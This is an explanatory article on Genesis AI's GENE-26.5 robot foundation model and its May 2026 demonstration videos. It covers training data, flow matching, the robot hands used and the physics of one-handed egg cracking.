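# The GENE-26.5 robot demonstrations: cooking, one-handed egg cracking, piano, Rubik's cube and pipetting

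## What Genesis AI showed in May 2026

GENE-26.5 is a robot foundation model, a neural network trained on large and varied data to turn camera images, touch, joint positions and instructions into robot movements. Genesis AI released it in May 2026 (hence the number), along with videos of a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands cooking a meal, pipetting, taping cables, solving a Rubik's cube and playing the piano. The company also uses the name for the whole system around the network, including the hardware, the training data and the software that drives the motors. According to Genesis AI, no person steered the robot in any of the videos, and all of them play at their original speed.

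### The company and the release

Zhou Xian, the chief executive, and Théophile Gervet, the president and a former researcher at the French AI company Mistral, co-founded Genesis AI, which works from Paris and San Carlos, California. The company began with an open-source physics engine, also named Genesis (King of Computer Media, *Genesis AI Unveils Its First Full-Stack Robot Model GENE-26.5*, 2026). A physics engine computes how objects move, collide and bend, so that a robot can practise in software before anyone risks real hardware. The newsletter The Rundown AI gave the simulator's top speed as 430,000 times real time, which would simulate a year in a little over a minute. In July 2025 the company came out of secrecy with a $105 million seed round led by the investment firms Eclipse and Khosla Ventures, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the French telecoms billionaire Xavier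 Niel also took part (Genesis AI, 2025). At the time, it planned to train a robot model on a mixture of simulated and real robot data, but by May 2026 it had shifted its emphasis to recordings of human hands at work. Six months after the videos, the company raised another $500 million, partly to build more of its own robot, Eno (Marchandon and Sterling, *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*, 2026).

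Genesis AI published two documents alongside the videos. The press release, *GENE 26.5* (2026), is dated May 6, and The Robot Report covered it the same day in *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026). A longer research post, *GENE-26.5* (2026), followed on May 7. Genesis AI used them to announce the model, a robotic hand the size of a human one, and a sensor glove that records people's movements as they work to provide training data. The company also said the model can run other makers' robots, according to Dawn's *French startup unveils AI model for robots, human-like hand* (2026).

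Genesis AI made stronger claims in its press release than in its research post. In the press release, it credited GENE-26.5 with "human-level physical manipulation capabilities" and called the tasks the most complex that robots had ever performed. In the research post, it wrote of "near-human level" and of an "early but important step". It also explained in the post that the system still ran on an existing hardware platform and that its new hand was the next stage. Someone who read only the press release could easily assume that the new hand did everything in the videos. Where the two disagree, the research post is more reliable because it includes the technical detail and the exceptions.

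### The nine videos

The research post contains nine videos of tasks:

- In the cooking video, which lasts about four minutes and has more than 20 subtasks, the robot cracks an egg with one hand, cuts up a tomato and prepares the food with a whisk, a salt mill, a spatula and a frying pan.
- In the lab video it picks up a pipette, fits a tip, moves liquid from a beaker into a tube, throws off the tip, screws a cap onto the tube and loads the tube into a centrifuge.
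- With the Rubik's cube, it holds the puzzle in the air and turns the faces with both hands, following moves that a separate solving program works out.
- It makes a smoothie from raw ingredients, following instructions in ordinary language, and pours it using both hands.
- A follow-up to the smoothie has it handle a drinking straw and the straw's thin plastic cover, then flip the straw the right way round within one hand.
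- In the grasping video it gathers four objects of different sizes into a single hand and drops them into the matching bins.
- For the wire harness (a bundle of cables of the kind that runs through a car), it gathers the cables, hangs them on stands and wraps them in tape.
- One piano video shows it playing *Ferris Wheel*.
- The other shows a clip from *Rush E*, a very fast piece.

Genesis AI says that one model with one set of weights (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns) performed everything except the piano. For the two piano clips, the company trained a separate program "for fun" and to test how quickly and accurately the arms follow commands. The press release nevertheless lists the piano alongside cooking and pipetting as something GENE-26.5 can do. Seven of the nine videos therefore bear on the claim that a single general model can learn many manual skills, while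 the piano clips mostly show how well the arms follow commands.

### What "autonomous" and "1x speed" mean

All nine videos have the same caption: autonomous, 1x speed. A robot is autonomous when its own software runs it and nobody steers it during the task. The usual alternative is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, often while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Discussions of robot videos often confuse two uses of teleoperation. An operator may steer the robot through the task itself, in which case the video shows the operator's skill, or may steer it beforehand to record examples from which the software learns. A robot trained on such examples can still perform the task autonomously.

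Genesis AI presents its glove as a cheaper substitute for teleoperation in training robots. Vivian Sun, a vice-president at the company, said in TechRadar's *A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel* that teleoperation is bulky and requires someone to stage every scene. To teach a robot jet engine repair, she said, a robotics company would need a jet engine in the building.

A robot working without an operator may still not be autonomous, because it could be repeating a fixed script. When the research group Epoch AI assessed autonomous robots, it excluded scripted machines as well as teleoperated ones, and noted that this removed the large majority of industrial robots now at work. A scripted arm can weld the same seam all day, but it will miss the seam if someone moves the part. Autonomy is interesting in a kitchen because the robot has to respond to changes, such as a tomato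 rolling out of place.

In the caption, 1x speed means that the video was not sped up. Genesis AI put the robot at about 60 to 70% of human speed, according to Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control*. The caption does not give the number of attempts behind each successful take.

### How much the robot had practised

One robot does seven different jobs in the demonstrations, but by the company's own account of the training, it could not start work in just any kitchen. Explaining why requires four terms. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the network learns from broad data about how hands and objects behave. In fine-tuning, the developers train it further on a small amount of data for a particular task. An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, used as a training example. A robot does a task zero-shot if it succeeds without any training on that task.

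The skills in the videos relied on fine-tuning. Genesis AI says that for most of the hard ones, the model needed less than an hour of robot data, or fewer than 200 episodes for skills that take under 20 seconds. That is little practice for a machine, and arguably the most impressive figure in the release, but the model still needed training on each task. The company describes zero-shot work in new places as its goal, which it calls "instant deployment".

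A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move. A hinge has one, while a human shoulder has three because it swings forwards, lifts sideways and twists. The hand Genesis AI designed has 20 motor-driven degrees of freedom, while a simple gripper whose two jaws open and close together has one. More degrees of freedom make more grips possible, but they also require the software to control more movements at every instant.

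### Why handling objects is harder than walking

Notebookcheck mentioned the egg-cracking alongside two recent athletic feats by robots. Unitree's H1 humanoid sprinted at 10.2 metres per second, faster than most people can run, and Toyota's CUE7 threw a basketball 25 metres. Notebookcheck said that robot hands still have a reputation for clumsiness.

Genesis AI explains the difficulty of handling objects in terms of contact. A robot finding its way through a building can treat the world as obstacles and free space, and it does well as long as it touches nothing. Walking requires contact, but except on surfaces such as ice or loose rubble, the ground stays still, each step resembles the last, and the robot can often recover from a bad one. When a robot handles an object, contact is the task itself, and the robot must apply the right force at the right moment to something whose weight, shape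 and slipperiness it can only estimate. To crack an egg, for example, it must press hard enough to break the shell without crushing it, and once the shell breaks, the fingers are holding two loose halves and a liquid instead of a rigid object.

In Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans*, Gervet used the Rubik's cube to explain what holding an object involves. A person who grips the cube too loosely will drop it, and even someone who seems to be holding it still is constantly making small corrections with more than 20 joints in the fingers, knuckles and wrists to stop it slipping.

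The length of the tasks also makes them difficult. A pipette can miss its tip by a few millimetres, and then none of the later steps can work. Small errors also carry forward, because an object that the robot picks up slightly crooked will still be crooked when the robot tries to put it somewhere. As a hypothetical example, a robot that got each step of a 20-step meal right 99% of the time, with independent failures, would still spoil nearly one meal in five. Long tasks such as the cooking run are therefore a harder test than a clip of any single step, however delicate.

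The company has a commercial reason to emphasise this. In its research post, it calls manipulation (the field's word for handling objects) the most valuable problem in robotics and says it makes up over 80% of physical labour. It gives no source for that figure, but the technical argument about contact does not depend on it.

### The five axes

Genesis AI says that it chose the tasks to put strain on different combinations of five qualities, which it calls axes.

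Spatial precision concerns where contact happens and how accurately the robot must place a tool or an object. The pipetting video requires the most of it, with millimetre tolerances and a tube cap one centimetre across. Temporal composition concerns when each action happens and how fast. Piano playing is the clearest example, because the robot must press each key at the right moment.

Contact richness refers to how many contacts the robot makes at once and how varied they are. In the grasping video, for example, one hand holds four objects, and each needs its own kind of grip. Contact coordination refers to how closely the contacts have to work together. The straw flip involves only one light object, so the contacts are few, but several fingers must move in step or the straw falls.

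Tool-mediated interaction means using an object outside the robot's body to do a task, whether or not the object was made for that task. The cooking video shows both kinds of use. The robot slices the tomato with a knife, braces the knife against the cutting board to change its grip, and then uses it to carry the diced pieces away.

The axes help explain why one manual task is harder than another, and why the company filmed seven different tasks rather than seven versions of picking things up. They are less useful for measuring performance. None of them covers how often the robot succeeds, how long it takes, or how well it works in an unfamiliar kitchen, which an employer would probably ask about first.

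### First reactions

Much of the early coverage was admiring. In the cooking video, the robot wipes egg yolk off its fingers with a towel. TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff wrote that this was so ordinary for a cook that he forgot for a second he was watching a machine. Schmidt and Vinod Khosla, both investors in the company, praised the work in the press release.

Other reactions mixed admiration with wariness. The *Forbes* columnist Koetsier wrote in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* that the demonstration felt like "a major moment for robotics", but described it as "supposedly fully autonomous". Notebookcheck found that many Reddit users admired the fine motor control, while some worried about jobs and some doubted that the scenes were real.

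The doubters could point to an earlier viral video of a pair of robot arms, disguised as bedside lamps, folding laundry. Landymore reported in *Viral Video of Robot Arms Folding Laundry Confirmed to Be CGI* that it was computer animation, though its creator insisted that a real prototype existed. On the radio programme Science Friday, the journalist James Vincent said that viewers should not always take robot videos at face value, because companies edit them selectively and a hidden operator may be in control. He also quoted the term "blind gymnast", used by Nvidia's director of robotics for a robot that performs a perfect backflip but cannot adapt to its surroundings.

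Selective presentation is a more plausible suspicion here than outright fakery. Notebookcheck reported the doubts about authenticity without mentioning any particular flaw in the footage, and faking it would have been reckless for a company courting industrial customers. Selective presentation is much more common, and a clip of one good run doesn't rule out many bad ones. Koetsier's own reservation was about what happens off camera. A few weeks earlier he had interviewed Tyler Habowski, a co-founder of the rival hand maker Kyber Labs, who told him, "There are literally zero robot hands deployed right now doing routine work."

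## How the robot was built and taught

Gervet told Fox News that chatbots could draw on the entire internet for training data, while robots "have always had a data problem". Hardly anyone has recorded manual work in a form that a robot could use. Genesis AI therefore recorded human hands on a large scale, trained a network on the recordings, and finished with a short period of practice on a real robot.

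### Recording human hands

The most detailed recordings come from the sensor glove. According to Genesis AI's research post, it tracks the fingers with an electromagnetic field and measures pressure across the whole hand. This kind of tracking works even when an egg or a pipette hides the fingers, although nearby metal, perhaps including a frying pan, can distort it. When someone cracks an egg, the glove can record how far each finger bends and how hard it presses as the shell breaks. The supply of recordings is limited because someone has to wear the glove, and Genesis AI depends on partner companies whose staff wear it while they do their normal jobs.

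The glove costs $300, according to *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (Popa, 2026). In its press release, Genesis AI called it 100 times cheaper than typical equipment, which would put the usual price at around $30,000 if both figures refer to the same glove. The company also reported that, in internal testing, the glove collected data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation. Genesis AI did not define efficiency in the release, so it could mean more recordings per hour, more usable recordings, or more recordings per dollar.

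The second source is head-mounted cameras, which film roughly what the wearer sees. They are easy to hand out in large numbers, and they capture everyday behaviour where it happens, such as a cook putting down a whisk to answer a question or a technician shutting a drawer with an elbow. But they don't record pressure, and the hand often hides the fingertips. In one-handed egg cracking, the palm and the egg may cover most of the action.

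Genesis AI's third source is video filmed from the outside, mostly taken from the internet. It covers the widest range of work of the three sources but is also the crudest record. Software has to estimate the position of the hands from a flat picture, often shot at a distance, and editors tend to cut the dull middle of a task. The video also doesn't show how tightly a cook holds an egg.

Genesis AI says that it and its partners have collected over 200,000 hours of data across these sources. It does not say how much came from each source, which matters because an hour of glove data contains much more about touch than an hour of internet video. The network would have had about 2,000 hours of glove data to learn about pressure from if the gloves supplied 1% of the total, and about 100,000 if they supplied half.

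### How flow matching produces a movement

The network then has to learn which movement suits a given situation. Simply training it to predict one movement from the camera image works badly when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose a salt mill stands between the hand and the pan. Half of the people in the recordings turn the wrist 30° to the right to get round it, and the other half turn it 30° to the left. A network trained to minimise the average squared error between its prediction and what the person did would predict 0°, which would send the hand into the mill.

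Genesis AI uses flow matching, a method that can keep both options open. The network learns to turn random noise into a plausible movement by small steps. Genesis AI names the method without giving its equations, but the usual form is short. Take a recorded movement $x$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement. (This $t$ has nothing to do with the time on the robot's clock. It only measures how far the clean-up has got.) Along the straight line from noise to recording, the mixture changes at a constant rate, $x - \epsilon$, which is the velocity. Training adjusts the network $v_\theta$ to predict that velocity, by making this quantity as small as possible:

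$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x - \epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $c$ for the information available to the robot, such as the camera images and the instruction. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many recordings, draws of noise and values of $t$.

Suppose, for example, that a person bent one finger joint to 40° and the random draw of noise is 10°. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40, or 17.5°. The correct velocity is 40 − 10 = 30. If the network predicts 22, it is off by 8, the squared error is 64, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this many millions of times, each time with another recording, draw of noise and $t$.

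To produce a movement, the robot's software draws fresh noise, uses the network to compute a velocity, moves the value a little way in that direction, and repeats. A network trained only on the 40° recording would steer every starting value to 40°. Starting from 0°, it would give a velocity of 40, and four steps, each a quarter of that, would take the joint angle through 10°, 20° and 30° to 40°. These steps happen in the computer, and only the finished movement goes to the motors.

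In the salt mill example, the method almost always avoids the collision in the middle. Suppose the noise has a typical spread (a standard deviation) of 20°, and halfway through, at $t = 0.5$, the wrist angle is 6° to the right. That value might lie on a path to the recording at 30° right, where the correct velocity is 48, or on a path to the one at 30° left, where it is −72. The path to the right is more likely, at about 86%, because the path to the left would have needed an unusually large draw of noise. The network learns the weighted average, 0.86 × 48 − 0.14 × 72, or about 31, and so pushes the angle further to the right. If the angle had been 6° to the left, the same calculation would have pushed it left. The random starting value therefore decides which way round the hand goes.

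A real movement has far more numbers in it. With 50 positions per joint over one second (an illustrative figure), two hands with 20 driven joints each would need 2,000 numbers, not counting the arms. Flow matching cleans up all of them together. This matters for grasping because the thumb and index finger have to follow the same method. If each joint's positions were generated separately, the thumb might follow one person's way of holding an egg and the index finger another's.

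### Filling in missing touch

GENE-26.5 also has to handle recordings that lack some of the inputs. Genesis AI describes the network as a model of the joint distribution over language, images, body position, touch and action, meaning it learns which combinations of these tend to occur together. Glove recordings include most of these kinds of data, head-camera recordings lack touch, and only the robot's own recordings include motor commands.

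According to the research post, the network infers the missing kinds of information "through denoising". The company gives no more detail, but in the common version of the technique, the software keeps the known boxes fixed, fills the blank ones with random noise, and runs the clean-up only on those. During training, it scores the network's output only where there is a real measurement to compare it with. Suppose that in the glove recordings, people hold an egg with a force of one to three newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). Given a head-camera clip of someone holding an egg, the software might start from a random value of seven newtons and end at two, or start from a different random value and end at 1.5.

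A value filled in this way is a guess based on how similar scenes felt to other people. A full milk carton and an empty one look the same on camera until somebody lifts them, so the network could reasonably supply the grip for either. Its guesses about touch can only be as good as the glove data behind them, and they are hard to judge without a breakdown of the 200,000 hours.

The same network can do different jobs, depending on which data it is given and which it has to fill in. It controls the robot when it is given the images and the instruction and fills in the action. It acts as a kind of simulator when it is given the action and predicts what the cameras will see next. It can also work out a movement from the images before and after it, which roboticists call inverse dynamics. This makes internet video much more useful, because cooking clips, for example, don't come with a record of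 joint angles.

Genesis AI also says that the design can use knowledge from existing networks. Vision-language models, which connect pictures with words, can help the robot recognise a whisk and interpret a request to use it. Video-generating models can supply knowledge of how liquids pour and objects fall. The company does not name any models it used for this.

### Practice on the robot

Human recordings alone don't teach the robot a finished skill. They contain no motor commands, and the robot's joints, weight and delays differ from a person's. Roboticists call these differences the embodiment gap. Genesis AI narrowed part of the gap by writing its own arm controller, and dealt with much of the rest by fine-tuning the network on recordings from the robot itself. The company doesn't describe how it made those recordings, but in its research post it writes of avoiding *exclusive* reliance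 on teleoperation, which suggests that operators still steered the robot for some of them.

Genesis AI says that most of the hard skills took under an hour of robot data at this stage, and that skills lasting under 20 seconds took fewer than 200 episodes. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 200 episodes of 20 seconds would total 67 minutes, and slightly fewer or shorter episodes would fit within an hour. Some hard skills may have needed more than an hour of data, but Genesis AI does not name any.

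Zhou gave Business Insider a different breakdown, saying that a 30-second skill took a few hours of human data and less than 30 minutes of robot data. Thirty minutes allows at most 60 runs of that length, so his robot figure is well within the published limit. Three hours of human data would be 360 performances, which the research post leaves out because it counts only robot data. By Zhou's account, the robot learned a skill from several hours of examples, most of which people performed with their own hands, rather than from the one hour that the post alone might suggest.

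The figure for the cooking run is harder to reconcile with the company's other numbers. Notebookcheck reported that the run needed several hundred recorded motion sequences but didn't define a sequence. The video lasts about four minutes and has more than 20 subtasks, so the average subtask takes 12 seconds or less. Three hundred sequences would total about an hour if each covered one subtask, or 20 hours if each covered the whole meal. One subtask per sequence seems more likely because it fits those other numbers much better. But 300 sequences over 20 subtasks would be only 15 for each, which is very few for a step as delicate as cracking an egg with one hand. The developers may have recorded far more attempts at the hard steps than at the easy ones, or the number may not include the human recordings.

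Genesis AI also tested how well the network could learn new tasks from little robot practice. It gave the network 20 to 30 minutes of data for each task and ran it on real robots. The company reports that networks with more pre-training learned faster from the same amount of practice and performed better in the end. This is the main commercial argument for collecting so much human data. If it holds, each extra hour of recordings would reduce the robot practice needed to teach every later skill, and a customer with an unusual job might need an afternoon of practice where competitors need weeks.

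### One set of weights for seven tasks

All the tasks except piano playing ran on what Genesis AI calls "a single model with shared weights". The same weights control both the knife and the pipette, so the network has to use the camera images and instructions to select the right skill. It would have been easier to fine-tune seven copies of the network, one for each task, because each copy could have lost any skills its task didn't require.

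Sharing one set of weights across tasks is an achievement because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Adjusting the weights to improve cable taping, for example, can make the network worse at handling eggs. The usual remedy is to train on a mix of examples from all the tasks. The company doesn't describe its procedure, but mixed fine-tuning would explain how a single network could have been trained on every task.

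According to the research post, Genesis AI kept the demonstrated tasks out of pre-training entirely and taught them during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. It's hard to see how that could be literally true of internet video, which is full of people cracking eggs, so the company presumably left out recordings it had made specifically for those tasks. The robot therefore learned to make a smoothie through targeted practice rather than working it out from its general knowledge of hands. The demonstrations show how well it performs tasks it has practised, but they reveal little about how well it would perform new ones.

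Shared weights matter to a prospective buyer. A factory that wanted one robot to bundle cables in the morning and sort parts in the afternoon would have only one network to maintain. An update to that network might improve all of its skills together, but it could also damage some of them, so someone would have to recheck every skill after each update.

### Which hands appear in the videos

The publicity strongly suggested that the robot in the videos used a hand designed by Genesis AI. The company's press release presented GENE-26.5 together with a "proprietary dexterous robotic hand" that "exactly matches the human hand". AIChief's *Khosla-backed robotics startup Genesis AI has gone full stack, demo shows*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes the glove as a double of the company's robotic hand. Gervet went further in his Fox News interview, saying that "our robotic hands" could make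 an omelette from start to finish.

According to the research post, however, GENE-26.5 runs on existing hardware, and the company's own design, Genesis Hand 1.0, will come in the next stage. A separate video in the post shows Hand 1.0 beside a human hand and then in motion, but the captions on the nine task videos don't mention it. The arms also came from an outside supplier, since the company describes replacing the supplier's controller with its own.

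Roboticists who watched the videos identified the hands as the Wuji Hand, made by the Chinese company Wuji Tech. Genesis AI did not name its hand supplier in either document, so the identification is based on the hands' appearance. The joint count doesn't help, because the Wuji Hand and Hand 1.0 both have 20 motor-driven joints. But the company's wording all but rules out Hand 1.0, and the Wuji Hand was already on sale. The task videos therefore very likely show a bought-in hand, probably made by Wuji. Gervet's "our" may have meant only the hands his company was using, but few Fox News viewers would have understood it that way.

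Pan Yunzhe founded Wuji in 2019 and spent four years working on motors for robots before he took outside investment, according to *与明势创投黄明明，聊聊舞肌“死磕”的非共识* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中金在线. The article is a friendly conversation between Pan and one of his investors, so its praise for the company should be read with some caution. It also mentions that Wuji released a glove for recording hand movements in January 2026, four months before Genesis AI presented its own. By then, several companies were pursuing the idea of teaching robots from gloves.

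### How the two hands differ

Designers of robot hands have to decide where to put the motors. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes hands whose motors sit in the forearm and pull on tendons, much as human muscles do, and cheaper hands in which small actuators move several joints at once through rods. One of these cheaper hands costs about $930 and has six independent movements. Genesis AI and Wuji both chose direct drive, in which each joint has its own motor nearby. This allows separate control of every joint, but the hand needs up to 20 small motors, which add cost and produce heat that has to be removed, and each finger has limited force.

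The main mechanical difference between the two hands is how their joints respond to a push on a finger. Genesis AI describes the joints of Hand 1.0 as back-drivable, which means a push on the fingertip can turn the motor backwards. The Wuji Hand's joints lock, according to the maker's specifications in *Physical AI* (2026), and its software controls them by position, giving each joint an angle for the motor to move to.

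| | Genesis Hand 1.0 | Wuji Hand (first generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Driven joints | 20 | 20, four per finger |
| Drive | Direct | Direct |
| Effect of a push on a finger | The joint gives way | The joint stays locked |
| Size | Same as a human hand | Close to a human hand |
| Appearance in the May 2026 videos | Beside a human hand and in motion, with no task | Probably in the task videos |

The Wuji Hand is strong for its size. In *Fingers as Legs* (2026), researchers attached a battery and a small computer to the back of one and trained it to crawl on its fingertips. Published weights for the hand differ. *Fingers as Legs* gives 738 grams before the additions, while *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* gives under 600 grams. The catalogue Humanoid Guide lists 900 grams for the hand and under 600 for its skeleton in the specifications, but its description gives under 600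 for the whole unit. The difference matters in a kitchen because the arm has to carry the hand as well as the frying pan.

Locked joints let a hand hold a heavy object without the motors straining to keep the fingers shut, but they make eggs harder to handle. If the software sends a fingertip to a point two millimetres inside the shell, a yielding finger presses gently and stops at the surface, while a stiff one keeps pushing until the shell breaks or the motor reaches a limit set in the software. *Physical AI* makes the general point that the same instruction can have different results on different robot hands. It recommends that developers log the control settings in force when they record data and use them again when the robot goes to work. People have no such settings to log, which is one reason a network that has learned from human hands still needs practice on the robot.

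### What the bought-in hand changes

Genesis AI says its glove creates a "1:1:1 mapping" between the glove, the wearer's hand and the robot's hand. In the strictest sense, this means if the wearer bends a knuckle by 40°, the robot can bend the matching joint by 40° and get the same result. Without that match, software has to convert the human movement into one that suits the robot, which roboticists call retargeting. Genesis AI says Hand 1.0 effectively removes the need for complex retargeting, and that almost nothing is lost in transferring movements from the person to the robot.

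Even small differences between the person's hand and the robot's make movements harder to copy. If a person's finger is eight centimetres long and the robot's is 10% longer, copying the joint angles exactly can put the robot's fingertip as much as eight millimetres from where the person's was. The software can match the fingertip's position instead, but the joints then need different angles, and the finger may arrive at a different slant or catch on the finger next to it.

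Some robot hands differ from human hands in ways that no conversion can fully correct. In *Transferring Contact, Not Just Motion* (2026), researchers fitted a Unitree G1 humanoid with several different hands and had it pick up objects, including an egg. They recorded a separate set of 50 demonstrations for each hand, with an operator wearing motion-tracking gloves. The Wuji Hand has 20 joints that all move independently. The Inspire hand has 12 joints but only six independent movements, because some of the joints bend together. If a person curls the end of a finger while keeping the knuckle straight, a hand like the Inspire may be unable to copy the shape. Judged by how independently its joints move, the Wuji Hand is a fairly close match for a human hand, and much of the glove data would have carried over to it.

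If the robot was wearing Wuji hands, the videos can't confirm that Genesis AI's glove and hand match one to one, because the company's own hand wasn't used. They may even weaken the case that an exact match is needed. The company argues that data about human hands transfers badly unless the robot's hand is the same as a person's. Yet the robot apparently needed little practice to cook, pipette and tape cables with a hand that Genesis AI did not design. Either the Wuji Hand was close enough, or the network and the fine-tuning made up the difference. Both explanations reflect well on the software and support the company's claim that it can run on other makers' robots, but they make Hand 1.0 look more like an improvement than a requirement.

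The company could reply that the mismatch made more practice necessary. With a truly identical hand, the robot might have needed ten minutes of practice instead of 50, or might have failed less often. This is plausible and would be easy to test by training the same network for both hands, giving each the same amount of robot practice, and counting the successes. Genesis AI's May documents contain no such comparison.

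It is also unclear how much the robot could sense by touch. Humanoid Guide lists the Wuji Hand as having no touch sensors, although its successor, the Wuji Hand 2, has them. If the filmed hands had none, the network could have learned about pressure from the gloves, but on the robot it would have had to rely on vision and joint positions and estimate the missing touch readings. But Genesis AI also says that a person and a robotic hand can share the glove's sensing system, so the developers may have added their own sensors to the hands they bought. The company has not claimed that the robot cracked an egg without any sense of touch.

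Even Hand 1.0 does not match the human hand exactly, because the human hand can move in more ways than 20 motors can reproduce. The Sharpa Wave, a rival hand described in *Physical AI*, has 22 driven joints. One of the extra joints is at the base of the little finger, where a similar joint helps people cup the palm around a ball or a handful of rice. Genesis AI made its hand the size of a human one and covered it in soft material that gives like skin, so it may well be close enough for most tools. A month after the videos, the company presented its first complete robot, Eno. Genesis AI's *Meet Eno* describes arms fitted with the company's proprietary hands, so later footage of Eno at work could finally show the glove and its matching hand together.

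## Cooking a meal and cracking an egg with one hand

In the four-minute cooking demonstration, the robot prepares eggs and a tomato. Gervet told Fox News that it made a full omelette, while Ulanoff at TechRadar saw lightly scrambled eggs. Genesis AI's research post names the tools and describes a few moments but does not list the 20-odd subtasks in sequence, though much of the order follows from the recipe. The robot has to crack the egg before beating it with the whisk, and it wipes yolk off its fingers with the towel during this preparation. It then pours the egg into the frying pan and uses the spatula. Salt from the mill could go in at almost any stage. Separately, the robot cuts up the tomato and carries the pieces away on the knife.

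Most of these steps leave room for error. A whisk that passes a centimetre to one side of its intended path still beats the egg. The spatula is less forgiving, because its edge has to lie flat on the pan to slide under the food, but a cook who misses can push again. A towel has no fixed shape, so nobody can plan exactly where the cloth will end up, though nearly any fold of it will take off the yolk. The wiping is also useful. Egg makes fingers slippery, and the next thing they pick up may be a knife. (TechRadar noticed that the robot's hands wore latex gloves, presumably to keep egg out of the joints.)

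Three months before the release, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated robot cooking as "early research stage", the lowest of its five grades. Robots had already made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich and cooked shrimp in a pan. But even for Zippy, a pair of robot arms that professional chefs use, people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. GENE-26.5 cuts up its own tomato, which is a real advance. Rivière and Denain also wanted a robot that could learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations by building on what it already knew. Genesis AI's robot had practised the meal in the video, and the company has not shown it learning a new recipe this way.

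### Cracking the egg

The company presents the egg crack as a demonstration of delicate force control and coordination between fingers. It does not describe the robot's grip. Most people who crack eggs with one hand hold one end of the egg with the thumb and first two fingers, and hold the opposite end against the palm with the other two fingers, which leaves the middle of the shell exposed. They crack the exposed side against something hard, then move the two groups of fingers apart so that the shell opens like a hinge.

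Holding the egg is the easy part. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. If two fingertips hold it from opposite sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5 (a plausible value for rubber on eggshell), each has to press with only 0.6 newtons to stop it falling. In *Safe Grasping with a Force Controlled Soft Robotic Hand* (2019), a robot hand lifted and shook an empty eggshell at six different grip forces, the strongest being four newtons, without breaking it. The margin between dropping an egg and breaking it is wide enough that even a crude method can work. The hand in *An Integrated Design Pipeline for Tactile Sensing Robotic Manipulators* (2022) has six touch sensors on each of its four fingers, and its software closed the fingers until most of them reached a preset pressure. The hand then shook and released the egg in a fixed sequence, and the egg did not break.

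Breaking an intact egg by squeezing it takes a force roughly equal to the weight of five kilograms. Liu, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Mechanical Design Principles of Avian Eggshells for Survivability*, pressed on the outside of halved eggshells at the dome and measured a breaking force of 49 newtons. They found that two cracks form. The first starts on the inner surface, directly under the load, at a force well below the breaking point. It stops almost at once because the dome's curve compresses the material just above it, and cracks don't spread easily through compressed material. The shell fails only when a second crack starts on the outer surface, a short distance from the load, and spreads. To check this, Liu and colleagues drilled small holes in some shells. A hole directly under the load didn't change the breaking force, but a hole where the second crack normally starts made the shell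 much weaker.

David Taylor of Trinity College Dublin writes in Atlas of Science's *Cracking eggs* that crushing an egg in the palm is almost impossible, but an egg with a small crack falls apart. This is why a cook strikes the egg instead of squeezing it harder. The strike briefly concentrates a large force on a small patch of shell while the fingers gently hold the rest.

The side is a natural place to hit an egg because a crack around the middle leaves two halves that the fingers can pull apart. Studies differ on whether it is also the weakest place. Liu and colleagues found that shells break more easily around the middle than at the ends. According to MIT News, an MIT team found similar peak forces whether the egg was on its side or on its end, but eggs on their sides absorbed more energy before cracking and broke less often when dropped from the same height. The MIT results seem more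 relevant to a strike because the team tested whole eggs and included impacts. They suggest that a robot has to hit the side of an egg somewhat harder than the force measurements alone would imply.

The force needed to crack an egg varies from egg to egg. The MIT study *Challenging common notions on how eggs break*, by Sutanto, Abu-Qbeitah and colleagues, puts the breaking force of an egg lying on its side at 45.2 newtons, give or take 5.5. *A Water-Hydraulic, Electronics-Free Robotic Hand for Remote Manipulation with Adjustable Transmission-path Compliance* (2026) used that figure to set a target of 40 newtons for pressing a robot fingertip against a raw egg as firmly as possible without breaking it, but warned that this did not guarantee safety. If the 5.5 is a standard deviation and the strengths of eggs follow a bell curve, about one egg in six would break below 40 newtons, and about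 one in five would survive 50. A robot that hits every egg identically will therefore hit some too hard and others too softly. The energy of a strike also grows with the square of its speed, so a hand that moves 10% too fast delivers 21% more energy.

A strike that is too weak may leave the shell whole or only dent it. Two thin membranes, together about a tenth of a millimetre thick, line the inside of the shell. Liu and colleagues found that they add almost nothing to the force needed to start a break, but afterwards they hold the broken pieces together and cause more small cracks. A dented egg therefore stays closed, and a second strike hits shell that is already in fragments, some of which may end up in the food. If the strike is too strong, the egg opens before the hand is over the bowl, or the side caves in and the fingers lose the firm edges they need for the next step.

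Separating the shell is probably the most delicate step. The thumb has to enter the crack, tear the membranes and push one half of the shell outwards while the other fingers hold the other half still. An eggshell is far weaker when pushed from inside. Liu and colleagues measured a breaking force of 2.6 newtons from inside, about a nineteenth of the force needed from outside. The force the shell can withstand therefore drops by more than 90% within a fraction of a second, just as the fingers start to pull.

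The stiffness of the fingers makes a large difference here. If the thumb went two millimetres too far, a soft finger that pushes back with one newton per millimetre would add two newtons of force, and a stiff one with ten newtons per millimetre would add 20. An intact egg in a light grip would survive either mistake. If the thumb were pressing on the inside of the shell, only the soft finger would stay under the limit, and the stiff one would snap off a piece of the edge or go into the yolk. If the robot in the video had the Wuji Hand, whose joints lock, its software had to compensate for this stiffness.

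The dish made the crack somewhat easier, because the robot was about to beat the egg and a broken yolk did not matter. A fried egg would have been a stricter test, though shell in the bowl would usually count as a failure in either dish. The yolk on the robot's fingers suggests that the crack was not perfectly clean.

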